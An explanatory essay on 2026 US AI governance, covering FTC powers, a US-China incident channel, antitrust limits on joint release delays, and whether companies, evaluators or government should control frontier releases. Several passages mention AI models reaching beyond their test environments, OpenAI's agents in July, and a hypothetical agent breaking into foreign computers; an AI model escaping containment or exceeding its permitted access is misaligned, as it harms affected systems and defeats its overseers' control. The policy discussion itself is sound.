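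The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has the legal power to demand documents and sue over deceptive practices. On 30 September an official confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, though it is not publicly known to have brought a case from this investigation. Its powers might give the accord a little force. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards, the FTC could treat that as deception. It would find it much harder to act against a company that never hired an auditor.

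### Talks with China

In late September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the American and Chinese governments. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, because the other country's government might otherwise mistake this for a deliberate attack. The two governments announced no limits on training or releasing models.

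Amodei wants to combine such talks with stricter export controls. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop Chinese users from renting American data centres remotely. He argues that a bigger lead would let American companies be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader can also spend more time on safety if the second team is further behind. But hostility between the teams shortens that time in the model, and export controls could well increase hostility. The controls might gain the Americans some months but make an agreement with China less likely.

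Trump uses the same rivalry to argue for lighter rules, since strict ones might let China catch up.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

A company can delay its own model for as long as it likes, but agreeing with competitors to delay may break the Sherman Act, an 1890 US law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

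Suppose companies A, B and C expect to have new models ready on 1 March, 1 April and 1 July.

In one example of a safety standard that is very probably lawful, engineers from the three companies design a test of whether an agent stays inside a sealed environment, and publish it for anyone to use. They don't discuss launch plans, and each company decides for itself whether its models must pass. Company A's model passes and goes on sale in March. The other two companies release theirs when they are ready.

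The three chief executives agree that nobody will launch before 1 September, so that everyone has time for safety work. This agreement is probably unlawful. A loses no customers by waiting because B and C must wait too. If customers spend $2 billion a month on older models, and A's launch would have cut prices by a fifth, they overpay by $400 million a month, or $2.4 billion over six months. Victims of an unlawful agreement can claim three times their loss, which here would be $7.2 billion.

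The executives' good intentions wouldn't help them much. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The court said, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition, and that judges could not make exceptions for cases where competition might be unsafe.

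Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would be legally awkward as a private agreement between companies, since it is partly a safety measure and partly a limit on how fast rivals may innovate. A statute would avoid this problem because Congress would be requiring the wait. Companies may also lobby together for a law, so the July letter was fairly safe legally.

Their enthusiasm in September was riskier, because four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had said that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and praise for the same essay from several chief executives is thin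 evidence of one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also kept releasing models all autumn.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would instead protect the sharing of information about threats. Companies can already share much of this information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that in 2014 the government advised that sharing technical details of cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law, but that this advice doesn't clearly cover the pace of development or release dates.

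Officials from both parties doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered a meeting to any company with a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

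Kanter is right about tests and threat reports, but Amodei's proposal that competitors agree on how fast to develop AI is more difficult, and it probably does require either an exemption or a law. A law is safer because companies that could set the pace in private could also choose one that suited their finances, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had chosen it for safety.

### Who should have the last word

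A company knows its own model best, and it can stop a research job in under a minute, much faster than any regulator. A company can also resist political pressure, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon demanded that it drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

But a company that delays a product loses revenue and can't make other companies wait. Even perfect management at Anthropic would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July. Amodei, who has as much reason as anyone to defend company control, concedes that the public is in danger if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments.

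Only a government can impose rules on the least careful company. It can also compare what happens across companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta separately disclosed in July and August that their models had reached beyond their test environments. An agency that received prompt reports might have recognized the pattern earlier. A government also answers to voters. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that officials could even order a temporary halt that is fairly simple to check, by requiring companies to use all their computing to serve users and none to improve models.

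Governments may misuse the power a licensing law gives them, or refuse to use it. The Trump administration, which would have held that power in 2026, tried to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, as Judge Lin found, and later switched off the company's best model without publishing any evidence. It also opposed most rules. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He didn't want to regulate the industry as a whole, but he might have used a licensing law against a company he disliked.

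David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected to government testing for other reasons. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait years for approval while China overtook the United States, and that the biggest companies would end up controlling the regulator.

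The fear that large companies will write the rules has some basis. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be less than a thousandth of OpenAI's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. A law can exempt small developers, though, as California's mostly does. Anthropic also asks that states remain free to regulate it more strictly and that injured people remain free to sue, which would be odd requests from a company that wants shelter from competition. The fear applies better to the White House Accord, because six of the richest companies in the world have agreed under it to meet regularly and set the industry's safety standards themselves, and no smaller developer signed.

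Outside evaluators could contradict a company that plays down a danger or a minister who exaggerates one. In June, a public report by METR on Fable 5's weakness would have been more useful than the competing statements from Sacks and Anthropic. But evaluators are unelected, there are very few of them, and they see only what the company shows them. They may also soften their reports if the company can end their access.

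Amodei's November outline divides the work sensibly. The company assesses its model first, outsiders test it, and the government can block it only by following a set procedure. A law could give evaluators a right of access that no company could withdraw, and let a judge quickly review an order to stop. The law would make officials give reasons, though it would still be necessary to trust them.

Such a law may have better prospects in the Congress that meets in January 2027, where the Democrats will have a majority, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). Trump could still veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. His term runs until January 2029.
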